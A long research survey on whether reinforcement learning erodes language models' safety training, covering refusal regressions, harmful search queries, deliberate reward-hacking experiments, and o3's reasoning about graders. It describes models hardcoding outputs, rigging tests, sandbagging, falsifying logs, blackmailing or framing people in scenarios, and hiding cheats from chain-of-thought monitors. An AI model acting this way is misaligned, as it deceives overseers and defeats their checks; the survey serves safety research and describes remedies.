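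The SFT group did worst, though some of its results look more like general damage than a loss of values. The smallest SFT model, s1.1-1.5B, refused every ordinary ethics question and scored below the Instruct model on all three maths tests. All three SFT models in the news-question test scored zero for exact answers, and the classifier marked most of their replies as refusals. A model that rarely finishes an answer could get these results without having become more cautious.

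Kini and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between each 1.5B model's answers and those of the Instruct version to measure how far the model had moved. On ethics questions, the divergence was 410 for the SFT model, 27 for the distilled model and 19 for DeepScaleR. The SFT model also had the worst regressions, as forgetting would predict. On the toxicity prompts, however, the divergence was 474 for the SFT model and about 350 for the other two, even though their toxicity was much lower. They say that the analysis is diagnostic and doesn't establish a cause.

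### Harmful requests that go through a search tool

All of the tests so far grade what a model writes to a user, but an agent can do something harmful before it refuses in its final answer. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in models that learn to use a search engine. It starts with the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), which are the right starting point for measuring erosion.

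The RL tasks were factual questions, many of which need several searches. In the right format, a correct answer earned a reward of 1.0 and a wrong answer earned 0.2, or 0.3 if the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. The reward did not measure harm, since the questions were harmless. Yang and colleagues then gave the models harmful requests and had another language model score how strongly the model refused, how harmless its whole response was, and how harmless each search query was. Scores ranged from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer. On 100 requests, these scores agreed closely with human ratings.

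With ordinary prompts, the models still largely refused harmful requests after RL. The 7B Qwen model's refusal score rose from 91.8 to 92.5 when it searched a copy of Wikipedia and fell from 95.8 to 91.1 when it searched the web. It usually declined and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of the act. The search queries were less consistently safe, particularly for Llama after RL, which scored about 97 for refusal but 38 to 41 for query safety.

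Yang and colleagues also tried prompts that made the model search before it could refuse, and its searches became much less safe. They report a fall of up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama relative to the Instruct models, but these percentages match their published scores only if the RL model with the early search is compared to the same model without it. Search safety for the RL-trained Qwen model, for instance, fell from 72.3 to 22.7. The percentages therefore measure the prompt's effect on a model that has already had RL. The Instruct models are also much less safe when they search first.

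Comparing both models under the early search gives a better estimate of RL's effect. In the table below, the RL scores are averages over the four main prompt variants and both search setups. The Instruct scores come from separate tests in the same paper, so the comparison is rough.

| Model, searching first | Refusal | Safety of search queries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 75 | 36–37 |
| Qwen 7B after RL | 75 | 30 |
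| Llama 3B Instruct | 79 | 23–28 |
| Llama 3B after RL | 81 | 18 |

On these numbers, RL had no visible effect on refusals and lowered search safety by roughly 5 to 10 points. That drop is far smaller than 69%, but other results in the paper support a real decline. The RL versions of Qwen scored lower than the Instruct model on each of the first five queries. When Yang and colleagues followed both models through 200 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose while search safety under the early-search prompts fell. GRPO did more damage than PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older RL algorithm that judges answers with a learned estimate of their value instead of a group average.

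The likely reason is that RL rewards queries that closely repeat the question, since these are usually the most useful for factual questions, and closely repeating a harmful request produces a harmful query. After RL, queries were more similar to the request under the early-search prompts than under ordinary prompts, with similarity scores of 0.86 and 0.62 for Qwen. RL also taught Qwen to keep refining its searches until it found an answer, while the Instruct model tended to search once and stop. This persistence is useful on factual questions but dangerous on harmful ones. The model isn't cheating to earn reward, so even a perfect answer checker wouldn't prevent the harmful searches.

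In one variant, Yang and colleagues made the response open with a refusal followed by a search. On the Wikipedia setup, the RL version of Qwen scored 92.5 for refusal, the same as with ordinary prompts, but the safety of its search queries fell from 72.3 to 46.0. Counting refusals alone would not detect this drop.

Whether this is erosion depends on what the Instruct model had learned. Its safety training taught it how to answer harmful requests, but probably very little about which searches to run. A score of 36 before any RL suggests that the earlier training never covered this behaviour well, and RL then made it worse.

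Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy. Before RL, they found a direction in the model's internal activations that separated harmful queries from harmless ones. During RL, they subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a query's activations leaned towards the harmful side. The method needed no harmful training examples and added 0.3% to the computation per step. It returned search safety to the Instruct level, with scores of 39.7 for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama, and barely reduced accuracy on factual questions. Penalizing a random direction instead had no effect. But the remedy only restores a low baseline, and they tested it on the same prompts that had exposed the problem, not against someone trying to get around the penalty.

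### Other reasons the results differ

Some of the apparent damage comes from letting a model reason before it answers. Yan and colleagues ran four Qwen3 models on harmful requests with their reasoning mode on and off, with no training in between. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 23.1% for the 32B model and by 6 to 8 percentage points for the other three. A study that compares an Instruct model answering immediately with a reasoning model that thinks first therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of reasoning at test time.

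Yan and colleagues traced part of this to particular attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. With reasoning off, Qwen3 receives an empty space where its reasoning would go, and some heads that support refusal focus on that space. Disabling them reduced refusals more than disabling random heads. With reasoning on, attention shifts elsewhere. This explains how a model can become less safe without any change to its weights, although Qwen's developers trained both modes, so training still has some effect on the comparison.

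Cho and colleagues largely avoided this confusion by starting every model's answer, before and after training, with the same phrase telling it to think step by step. This gives a cleaner estimate of what RL did to the weights, but it means they didn't measure the harm a user would see on switching from a model that answers directly to one that reasons. When they removed the phrase from the prompts for their 32B RL model, the harm scores changed.

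The studies also grade different parts of the output. Kini and colleagues scored only the final answer a user sees, while Yang and colleagues also scored the reasoning and every search query. A model that reasons through a harmful plan and then declines would do well on Kini's audit and badly on Yang's search test, so a loss on one measure doesn't contradict stability on the other. Both choices are reasonable, because a chatbot's hidden reasoning may harm nobody, whereas an agent has already run its searches by the time it declines.

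In safety-tuned models, the measured loss of refusals from RL alone ranges from nothing to a few points. Tülu 3 dropped 1.7 points during RLVR, and Elcock and colleagues found an average shift of 1.5 points under RL. SFT on reasoning data often does much more damage, so a reasoning model that went through both can be far less safe than its Instruct relative even if RL had almost no effect.

That small figure is not a reliable forecast for frontier models. The largest model in these RL experiments has 32 billion weights, and Kini and colleagues say they couldn't afford to test 70-billion-weight models. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration once and followed the decline over only 200 steps, while even the open Olmo 3.1 trained for 2,300. Their curves suggest that the decline grows with more RL over those 200 steps, so a run ten times as long could produce a much larger one. The decline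 could also level off, and no experiment here is long enough to tell.

The tasks were also narrow. Most of the RL runs rewarded maths or factual answers that matched a known answer, which leaves a model few ways to get the reward without doing the work. Frontier developers train on long coding and agent tasks, where a model can get an unearned reward much more easily.

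## Rewarding models for cheating and testing them elsewhere

Several groups have deliberately left loopholes in coding tasks, used RL to train a model to exploit them, and then tested the model in situations unrelated to code. Anthropic began this line of work in November 2025, when it reported that models that had learned to hack its production coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) summarize that report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Researchers elsewhere have since run similar experiments on open models. In some, the misbehaviour spread beyond coding, while in others the model learned to cheat on the coding tasks but did nothing worse.

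### When learning to cheat spreads

Jose and Stastny's experiment comes closest to testing erosion directly, because their starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, had already been through Meta's safety training. In their main condition, the model underwent only RL between the first and last measurements.

Jose and Stastny changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that the tests were wrong. A correct program fails these tests, so the model can earn the reward only by exiting early or hardcoding outputs, the two tricks described in the first section. The model's instructions described both tricks, with a worked example of each, and neither invited nor forbade their use. Training used GRPO and lasted only 24 steps. Jose and Stastny ran each condition five times and trained other copies of the model on a robust version of the environment.

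The models that learned to hack were hacking on nearly 100% of attempts by the end, as the reweighting formula predicts for tasks with no honest solution.

Jose and Stastny then gave the models three tests. The first was the trading-assistant scenario from the first section, in which the model can frame a colleague. In the second, Monitor Disruption, the model learns that a company will soon use a system that can detect misalignment from a model's internals, and the model has information it could use as blackmail to stop the project. The third was Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one language model stages a scenario over several turns and a judge scores the transcript. Jose and Stastny used 101 of Petri's scenarios and eight of its scoring scales. Some scales measure serious faults, such as deceiving a user unprompted or helping with clear misuse. Others are vaguer, such as whether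 the model did anything "disappointing" or anything that needs attention. The overall score is the average of the eight scale scores and the rates from the first two tests.

Misalignment rose as models learned to hack, with no such rise in runs where they never learned to. The increase was modest. The average over the nine measures other than Monitor Disruption went from 0.265 before RL to 0.298 after it. The original Llama scored about zero on Monitor Disruption, so its average over all ten measures was roughly 0.24. All five hacking runs ended above that, though the lowest was only 0.25.

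The runs that never hacked are a weaker control than they seem. On problems with wrong tests, a model that doesn't cheat never earns a reward, so its weights barely change and its misalignment score should stay about the same. If the robust version kept the wrong tests, it has the same weakness, because no answer could pass. A stronger control would be a copy of Llama that learned a lot from solving problems honestly.

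The experiment also reinforces cheating only a little, because once every answer in a group cheats successfully, the advantages fall to zero again and learning stops. Jose and Stastny estimate that each run gets roughly one transition's worth of hacking updates, however early the transition comes. A commercial run covers many environments with different loopholes, so its model could keep getting rewards for new kinds of cheating.

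Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, used a wider range of starting models. They trained Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion weights, and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models, with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were competition programming problems, filtered until Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, solved only about 5% of them. The environment had three loopholes. A program could exit early, return an object that compares as equal to anything, or change the test framework's settings so that failures are reported as passes.

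In one setup, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention them, but the model had earlier trained on about 70,000 generated documents that described the hacks. All four models learned to hack under most training settings in the first setup, but only the Olmo models did in the second.

Golechha and colleagues based their wider tests on the six in the Anthropic study but replaced the graders, which had been counting gibberish and confused answers from small models as misaligned. The new judge counted an answer as misaligned only for things like clearly evil intent, power-seeking or deliberate harm. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers in their most misaligned prompted runs and in all the document runs that learned to hack. The first two tests are sets of questions, one from Betley and colleagues' work on insecure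 code, and the next two are staged scenarios.

| Model and setting | Betley questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 7B, prompt, KL penalty | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 4.3 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
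| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

The averages are only possible if scores on the two tests not shown were close to zero. Nearly all the misalignment therefore comes from two scenarios where the model can gain something by blackmailing or framing a person. GPT-OSS 120B barely changed. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the misalignment was inconsistent, unlike the hacking.

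For comparison, they also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the standard way of producing emergent misalignment, and its average on the same tests rose by only about 4 points. The low averages after RL may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to get a high score on these tests with open models of this size.

The largest numbers in the table are weak evidence about whether RL erodes safety training. In the document setting, the Olmo models received only the documents and a short round of instruction tuning between pretraining and RL, so they had little safety training to lose. The documents alone also raised the misalignment of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any RL. The prompted runs are better evidence, because GPT-OSS was a finished product and the Olmo models had completed supervised fine-tuning. The rates in these runs are lower, but most models still did worse on the two scenarios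 than copies that got the same RL with the loopholes disabled.

One of those copies, Olmo 7B in the document setting, also drifted slightly towards misalignment even though it could not hack. This made the excess misalignment in the hacking runs less clearly significant. It is slight evidence that RL can do some damage without any cheating, as the forgetting account would predict.

Some misaligned behaviour may also have gone unseen. Golechha and colleagues added phrases to the prompts of a reward-hacking Olmo 32B model and found that hints of an evaluation reduced its misalignment more than instructions to behave well did. In Monitor Disruption, the judge scored every answer that contained explicit reasoning about being tested as aligned. The samples were small, and the researchers tried this on only two models.

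### Reasoning that leaves out the cheat

Golechha and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty slowed the learning of hacks but mostly didn't prevent it. With $\beta=0.02$, the models often worked through the problem honestly in their chain of thought and then submitted a hack, even though the prompt told them to keep their reasoning faithful to their answer. Without the penalty, they more often discussed the hack in their reasoning.

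The way training calculates the penalty may explain this. The penalty grows with every token that departs from what the start model would have written. A long passage about cheating departs in many places, whereas a hack in the final code may take a single line. The model can therefore earn the reward with the smallest penalty by keeping its usual reasoning and changing only the code.

Developers often look for cheating by reading the chain of thought. A developer who adds a KL penalty to protect the earlier safety training could end up with a model that cheats as often but is harder to catch because it mentions the cheating less.

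Golechha and colleagues also saw more misalignment without the penalty. They suspect that a model which cheats without reasoning about it has memorized a trick, and that this affects the rest of its behaviour less. The evidence for this is thin, because Olmo 7B averaged 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it in the table above, so the difference comes mainly from the 32B model. They also describe the link between the penalty and unfaithful reasoning as tentative because they haven't repeated these comparisons with more random seeds.

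### Cheating without wider misbehaviour

The strongest evidence against a general spread comes from Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5 without a KL penalty. They didn't tell the models about any loopholes, either in the prompt or in earlier documents. Instead, they used a curriculum that encouraged exploration to help the models find the hacks themselves.

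The environments were also more varied than in the other studies. Yudelson and Ivanov modified existing software-engineering tasks and built new ones, hoping that a model facing many different loopholes would learn to look for loopholes in general. In one environment, the tests differed from problem to problem, and Yudelson and Ivanov thought no single hack could pass them all, but both models found one. GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success.

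Both models began cheating frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. The cheating carried over to some new tasks, including a chess game against a strong engine and a timing task in which the model learned to compute its answers before the clock started. It carried over less to a maze task, where the models could have found and exploited the file with the reward function. They did so the few times they looked, but usually they tried their first idea and stopped.

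Training barely changed the results on the wider tests. Both models scored close to zero on the six tests from the Anthropic study before and after training, except on Monitor Disruption, which Kimi sometimes failed even before the RL. The original and trained versions of GPT-OSS did not differ significantly on Petri. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to cause misalignment by telling a model, partway through training, that cheating was profoundly unsafe and that it must never do it. Cheating fell and then rose back, the model never mentioned the instruction in its reasoning, and its misalignment scores did not change.

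They conclude that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, without acquiring a bad character or a strong drive for reward. This fits neither the persona account nor the reward-seeking account well. A dishonest persona should have shown up in the wider tests, and a reward-seeker would have searched the maze task harder.

Yudelson and Ivanov say their null result may be due to too little training. Kimi was hard to train, and in one of the main environments it never discovered a hack. GPT-OSS started to produce random tokens at the end of its run. The researchers discarded that part, but the underlying problem may have affected earlier checkpoints too. Nearly all the tasks were software engineering.

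### Where the first cheat comes from

RL can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally, so it matters how a model first comes to cheat. In the earlier experiments, the idea of cheating came from hints and documents. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a more ordinary source, a handful of bad examples in the supervised data.

Khalifa and colleagues use a number puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle and its test are in separate files, and the model can edit both. It can solve the puzzle by writing a correct expression, or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes. Because a program can check the arithmetic exactly, the researchers could measure real success separately from the reward.

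Only two of the eight instruction-tuned models that went straight into RL, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, although the loophole was open the whole time. This is encouraging for anyone worried about the erosion of safety training, but it may be due more to the puzzle than to the models, since the models could solve many instances of it honestly.

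Next, Khalifa and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write 16,000 example solutions. As developers commonly do, they kept only the ones that passed the tests, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190 examples, were cheats. The filter couldn't remove them because successful cheats pass the tests. After supervised training on this set, the models still almost never cheated. Once RL began, most of the larger models learned to cheat within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on more than 96% of puzzles.

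This fits the reweighting formula, because a few examples were enough to give cheating some probability, which RL could then increase. Some models lost real skill during training, as cheating replaced solutions they used to find.

The effect differed a lot between models. Llama 3.1 8B stayed honest even after training on the cheats. Llama 3.2 3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the original data, but about 80% of the time when cheats made up 5% or more of a smaller training set.

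Khalifa and colleagues then tested three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and had another language model judge which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of cheats rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after RL. In training, the model had learned to override the test file, but on HumanEval it hardcoded the visible answers, so the tendency to cheat can spread beyond a specific trick. The results show only one of the kinds of erosion described in the first section, more cheating on tasks, because Khalifa and colleagues didn't test for deception or sabotage.

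### What best explains the split

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Start model | What the model knew about loopholes | Tests of wider misbehaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompt explained them | Two scenarios and Petri, scored by degree | Modest rise |
| Golechha and colleagues, prompt | Olmo 3 after SFT, GPT-OSS | Prompt explained and forbade them | Six tests with a strict judge | Rise on two tests, little for GPT-OSS 120B |
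| Golechha and colleagues, documents | Olmo 3 with little post-training, GPT-OSS | Earlier documents described them | Same six tests | Highest rates, in Olmo only |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Nothing | The same six tests, Petri and others | No change |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Small Qwen and Llama models | Could edit the tests; some saw about 190 cheats | Other coding tasks only | More cheating |

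The tests differ in how bad an answer must be to count, which explains why their numbers are on such different scales. A score of 0.3 on a scale that counts disappointing answers isn't comparable with 4% from a judge that counts only evil ones. But this doesn't explain why Yudelson and Ivanov found no change on either kind of test.

Documents about hacking aren't necessary either, since misalignment also rose in the two experiments that used only a prompt. They may strengthen the effect. On the framing scenario, Olmo 7B's rate was 18% with the prompt and 39% and 65% with the documents. But the document runs also started from a model with much less post-training, so the higher rates could come from either difference or both.

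Hints in general fit the results better. Both groups that saw wider misbehaviour had told their models about the hacks, and the group that hadn't saw no wider misbehaviour. A model that is told a trick is cheating might connect its behaviour with dishonesty, which it wouldn't necessarily do if it found the trick by itself. Yudelson and Ivanov raise a version of this idea for documents.

The starting model is a better explanation than the hints, though. GPT-OSS 120B, the one model that two of the groups trained, hardly changed when Golechha and colleagues described the hacks in the prompt, and its misalignment fell when they combined the prompt with the documents. It also didn't change when Yudelson and Ivanov gave it no hints, and the lack of hints can't explain that result because the model didn't become more misaligned with hints either. Olmo did become more misaligned in the same environment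 with the same prompts.

Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that the choice of model is the main reason for the difference, because both of their models became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. That shows the models can become misaligned, but not that RL on loopholes would make them so. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-OSS and Kimi are reasoning models that had already gone through a lot of outcome-based RL. They may have learned to see a coding reward as a game with no bearing on how to treat people. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the Olmo checkpoints had no comparable history. This is a guess, and GPT-OSS 20B is evidence against it, since it reached 18% on Monitor Disruption. Training Llama on the varied environments without hints, and Kimi on the 103 impossible problems with hints, would help settle the question.

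The contrast with insecure code also shows that imitating bad behaviour differs from being rewarded for it. SFT can teach a model text it would never have produced, and every token pulls it towards the character of whoever wrote the text, whereas RL reinforces only the model's own attempts. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of low-stakes hacking across many kinds of task. The models learned to hack in new ways, and some became misaligned more broadly. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that the starting model matters here too. After fine-tuning on one set of exploits, GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar exploits more often whether or not they were asked to, but Qwen models did so only when asked. These results show what learning to cheat can do to a model,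 but they are poor evidence of how much damage RL does.

### Closing the loopholes

If the damage comes from rewarding cheating, removing the opportunity to cheat should prevent most of it. The controlled experiments mostly support this. Jose and Stastny found that models trained with the loopholes closed ended up less misaligned than models that exploited them, and Golechha and colleagues mostly found the same.

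Removing loopholes from training environments is difficult in practice. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of cooperating agents, describes an audit before training and a continuing search for loopholes during it. The developers made 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments. Several widely available environments gave away the answers. One returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the official fix in the project's version history. Others were broken, including one in which 982 tasks lacked the programs needed to check them. The developers describe the training run itself as the real test, because the agents kept getting better at maximizing the reward.

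Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more systematic method. The developers had a "hack agent" search each coding environment for leaks and weaknesses, patched what it found, and ran it again until it could not exploit any environment. This is sensible, but it guarantees only that this particular agent found nothing more. A model may become better than this agent at finding exploits during training, and GPT-OSS beat an environment that Yudelson and Ivanov had designed to have no universal hack. One of the leaks in *Avalon-M1* was in a MiMo coding environment that contained reference solutions on a side branch, although this may have been an earlier release than the ones the hack agent checked.

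Developers can also reduce cheating while a loophole remains open. Khalifa and colleagues removed the roughly 190 cheats from the supervised data before training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its cheating stayed near zero throughout RL. It solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method they tried. They needed an exact check of the real answer to find the cheats, but they had to run it only once.

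Where nobody can clean the data, they recommend a penalty during RL. If a simple file comparison shows that the model has tampered with the task or the test, the reward drops by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger penalties worked better, and the effect lasted outside the training tasks. On HumanEval, the share of cheats fell from 38% to 15%. Even under the largest penalty, a detected cheat earns 0.25, while an honest failure earns nothing. The penalty works when the model can solve the task, because solving it honestly then earns a higher reward. On problems like the 103 with wrong tests, cheating would still earn the most.

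Forbidding cheating in the prompt was a worse option. It reduced cheating quickly, but the model stopped solving the puzzles under the stricter wording and solved about 40% of them under the milder one.

A different kind of KL penalty seems more promising than the one Golechha and colleagues tested. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a penalty that applies only to the model's predictions over the prompt text, not to its answers. On three tasks where ordinary training produced hacking rates of up to 100%, this penalty kept them under 3% without changing the reward or the environment, and accuracy on the real task stayed the same or improved. The idea is that a model learns to hack partly by changing how it represents the task, and the penalty limits that change. Because it doesn't penalize unusual reasoning, it also avoids giving the model an incentive to keep a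 cheat out of its chain of thought.

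## What developers have seen in their own models

The experiments with planted loopholes used open models and fairly short training runs. Frontier companies run much more capability RL than that, but they rarely publish measurements from before and after it. The most detailed exception is *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), which compared checkpoints from one part of the capability RL for OpenAI's o3. Bronson Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Jenny Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

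OpenAI ran this part of the RL before o3 had any safety training, so the checkpoints had none to lose. The study shows what capability RL adds to a model, which safety training then has to deal with.

### Reasoning about the grader

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming", a term from tabletop games, to mean a model's reasoning about grading and oversight, including whether it is being tested. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. A model may also correctly recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying a harmful instruction.

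The study tested the model on alignment tests, which were staged scenarios where it could lie, underperform on purpose or seek power, and on capability tests, which were hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses internally. On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment scenarios. On the capability tests the share stayed at zero, so the model had not simply started calling everything an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense, as measured by an automated monitor that read the chain of thought, rose on both kinds of test.

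Schoen and Nitishinskaya then looked closely at five of the scenarios. In one, the model fills in a private survey that will decide which extra powers it gets in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the powers if the answers look too power-seeking, and the researchers check whether the model changes its answers. In another, the model has to log readings that exceed a limit while under pressure to falsify them. In a third, the model gets an impossible software task, and the researchers check whether it claims to have finished. The fourth tests for deliberate underperformance, and the fifth tests for deception in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

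By the end of this stage, the model wrote at length about how its answer might be scored. On the software task, it considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted and whether they would detect its workaround. On the log task, it guessed that the grader might look for certain keywords. On the survey, it tried to work out which answer would be marked correct and so maximize the reward. It used "the evaluation" and "the training environment" almost interchangeably, so it was hard to tell whether it thought it was being tested. It also searched its surroundings more often for a grader that it assumed was there.

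The model's vocabulary also changed. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in the run but became more common, and the model increasingly used them for something outside the scenario that was observing or grading it. It mentioned "Redwood", apparently a loose label for anything to do with AI safety testing, more often than "OpenAI". The researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to spot these terms, so a monitor that searched only for words like "test" or "reward" would have missed some of the increase.

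### Ruling out simpler explanations

On the log task, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the share of attempts with metagaming rose steadily during training, while the number of reasoning tokens per attempt stayed about the same. Longer reasoning therefore can't explain the rise there. It could still contribute in scenarios where the reasoning did get longer, since a longer chain of thought has more room for any topic, including graders.

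The model seems to have become more inclined to think about tests without becoming much better at recognizing them. When the researchers showed it transcripts afterwards and asked which came from tests and which from real use, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same stretch of training.

The most informative check uses Sandbagging QA, the scenario about deliberate underperformance. The prompt states that the model is in an evaluation and that developers won't deploy it if it scores above a certain threshold. The researchers also ran a counterfactual version in which a score below the threshold blocks deployment. Both versions mention an evaluation, a threshold and a consequence, but talk of being evaluated rose significantly over the run only in the original version. This held for a wide range of definitions of "eval awareness".

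If RL had only made the model suspicious, or taught it to repeat the word "evaluation" whenever a prompt contained it, the rise should have appeared in both versions. In the reversed version, the model has no dilemma because a good score satisfies the user and avoids the bad consequence. In the original, a good score leads to the bad consequence, and the model starts reasoning about what the people behind the test want. This reasoning therefore seems to be a response to a conflict between the instructions and the incentive.

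That doesn't show what the model was trying to do. It may have been considering whether to sandbag or puzzled by an odd rule. At the end of this stage, 23.5% of attempts on the scenario contained metagaming, but only 1.7% ended in sandbagging.

### What did not get worse

Misbehaviour did not consistently rise with this reasoning. On the survey scenario, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during training but did not change significantly overall. In many of the other alignment tests, it rose or stayed similarly high. These high rates are less alarming than they look, because developers had not yet trained the model to behave otherwise, and the log scenario gives the model a goal and strongly pushes it to pursue that goal.

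The rate of successful reward hacking the researchers observed stayed very low across all the training environments. They also found no misaligned persona of the kind some models take on after training on insecure code. On two of the test sets from Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, the model showed no misaligned behaviour or reasoning.

In the experiments with deliberate loopholes, models learned to cheat, and some began to frame colleagues. Here the model rarely cheated successfully but still came to think constantly about graders. Closing every loophole would remove the reward for cheating, but it probably wouldn't stop metagaming from growing, because thinking about the grader also helps on honest tasks. A model that considers what the hidden tests might check will handle more unusual inputs and pass more often, so RL strengthens that habit too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that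 long RL on capable models may select for metagaming generally, and they report the same rise in more recent OpenAI training runs.

Of the three accounts of how damage could spread, reward-seeking fits best. Forgetting would not produce an elaborate new habit, and under the persona account we would expect some change of character. But the evidence for reward-seeking is also ambiguous, because the model's stated reasons were so tangled that readers could not tell why it acted. Before some of its misaligned actions, the model argued at length that the developers must secretly want them.

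The researchers tried steering, which pushes a model's internal activations along a chosen direction. They used a direction meant to separate "test" from "deployment". The results were mixed and didn't settle the matter. In some scenarios, pushing either way removed the misaligned actions, which suggests that the model wasn't basing its choices on that distinction.

### A direct conflict between instruction and reward

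The staged scenarios are complicated, and a model could misread them. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a follow-up post on the same training run, describes a much simpler test. The prompt gives the model an instruction about what to output, while a separate field hints that an odd number would earn the reward. The researchers counted how often an early RL checkpoint, a late one and the released version of o3 followed the hint.

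The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either of the others under every wording the researchers tried. It stopped following the hint when the field's name implied something undesirable, such as "cost" or "loss", and over the course of training it became more likely to follow fields called "score" or "grade". So the model wasn't just copying the most conspicuous text in the prompt. When the researchers wrote the hint in an almost unreadable programming language, the late checkpoint decoded it in its chain of thought and then used it.

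Warnings helped only partly. The late checkpoint sometimes still followed the hint when the prompt said that doing so was misaligned and unwanted, and even when it said that the answer would almost certainly be audited. When the prompt said that a person would review its reasoning, the model often concluded that this was a bluff, because nobody could review so many responses.

The released o3 followed the hint less often, and commenters on the post discussed what the training in between had done. One reader suggested that capability RL creates a drive towards reward, that safety training undoes or at least masks it, and that further RL probably brings it back. Someone replied, agreeing with the general picture and saying that the drive was at least "definitely not completely undone".

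Another participant was more optimistic, arguing that OpenAI probably hadn't trained on prompts like this one, so the improvement suggests that the safety training generalized and that o3 mostly behaved better for the right reasons. One of the researchers disagreed, pointing out that the released o3 still cheats on real tasks and that, when it doesn't use the hint, it often writes at length that it must be in an alignment test. He hadn't yet run the experiment that would show whether this reasoning causes the restraint. If it does, o3 still has the drive to cheat and suppresses it when it thinks it is being tested.

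### What later alignment training changed

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the late checkpoint with the released o3 on three of the scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts in each. They did not report rates of misaligned action for the software task.

| Scenario | Metagaming, late RL | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late RL | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
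| Impossible software task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Almost nothing changed on the software task, but on the sandbagging scenario metagaming more than doubled and deliberate underperformance became about six times as common. The researchers call this case rare. The released model seemed to underperform at least partly to avoid restrictions on its deployment or abilities, and the behaviour persisted through many changes to the prompt. The model became less safe on this measure while its developer was trying to make it safer, although the table doesn't separate the effect of the alignment training from that of anything else OpenAI did before release.

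In the log scenario, falsification nearly disappeared in the released model, but so did the written metagaming, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the model had stopped thinking about the grader or had stopped writing about it. The late checkpoint falsified the log in 95.2% of attempts, while only 54.9% of attempts contained metagaming, so in at least 40% it falsified the log with no visible metagaming. Because the model didn't need to mention a grader to cheat, the near-absence of such mentions in the released model is weak evidence about its motives.

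They explain how a model could go through alignment training without changing much underneath. Suppose the model already reasons about what each environment rewards. When it gets a low reward for a harmful answer, it can either learn that harming people is wrong or slightly revise its guess about what this kind of environment rewards. Both changes produce the same good answers in training, and the second may be smaller. The two resulting models would behave differently only in situations that don't appear to be graded.

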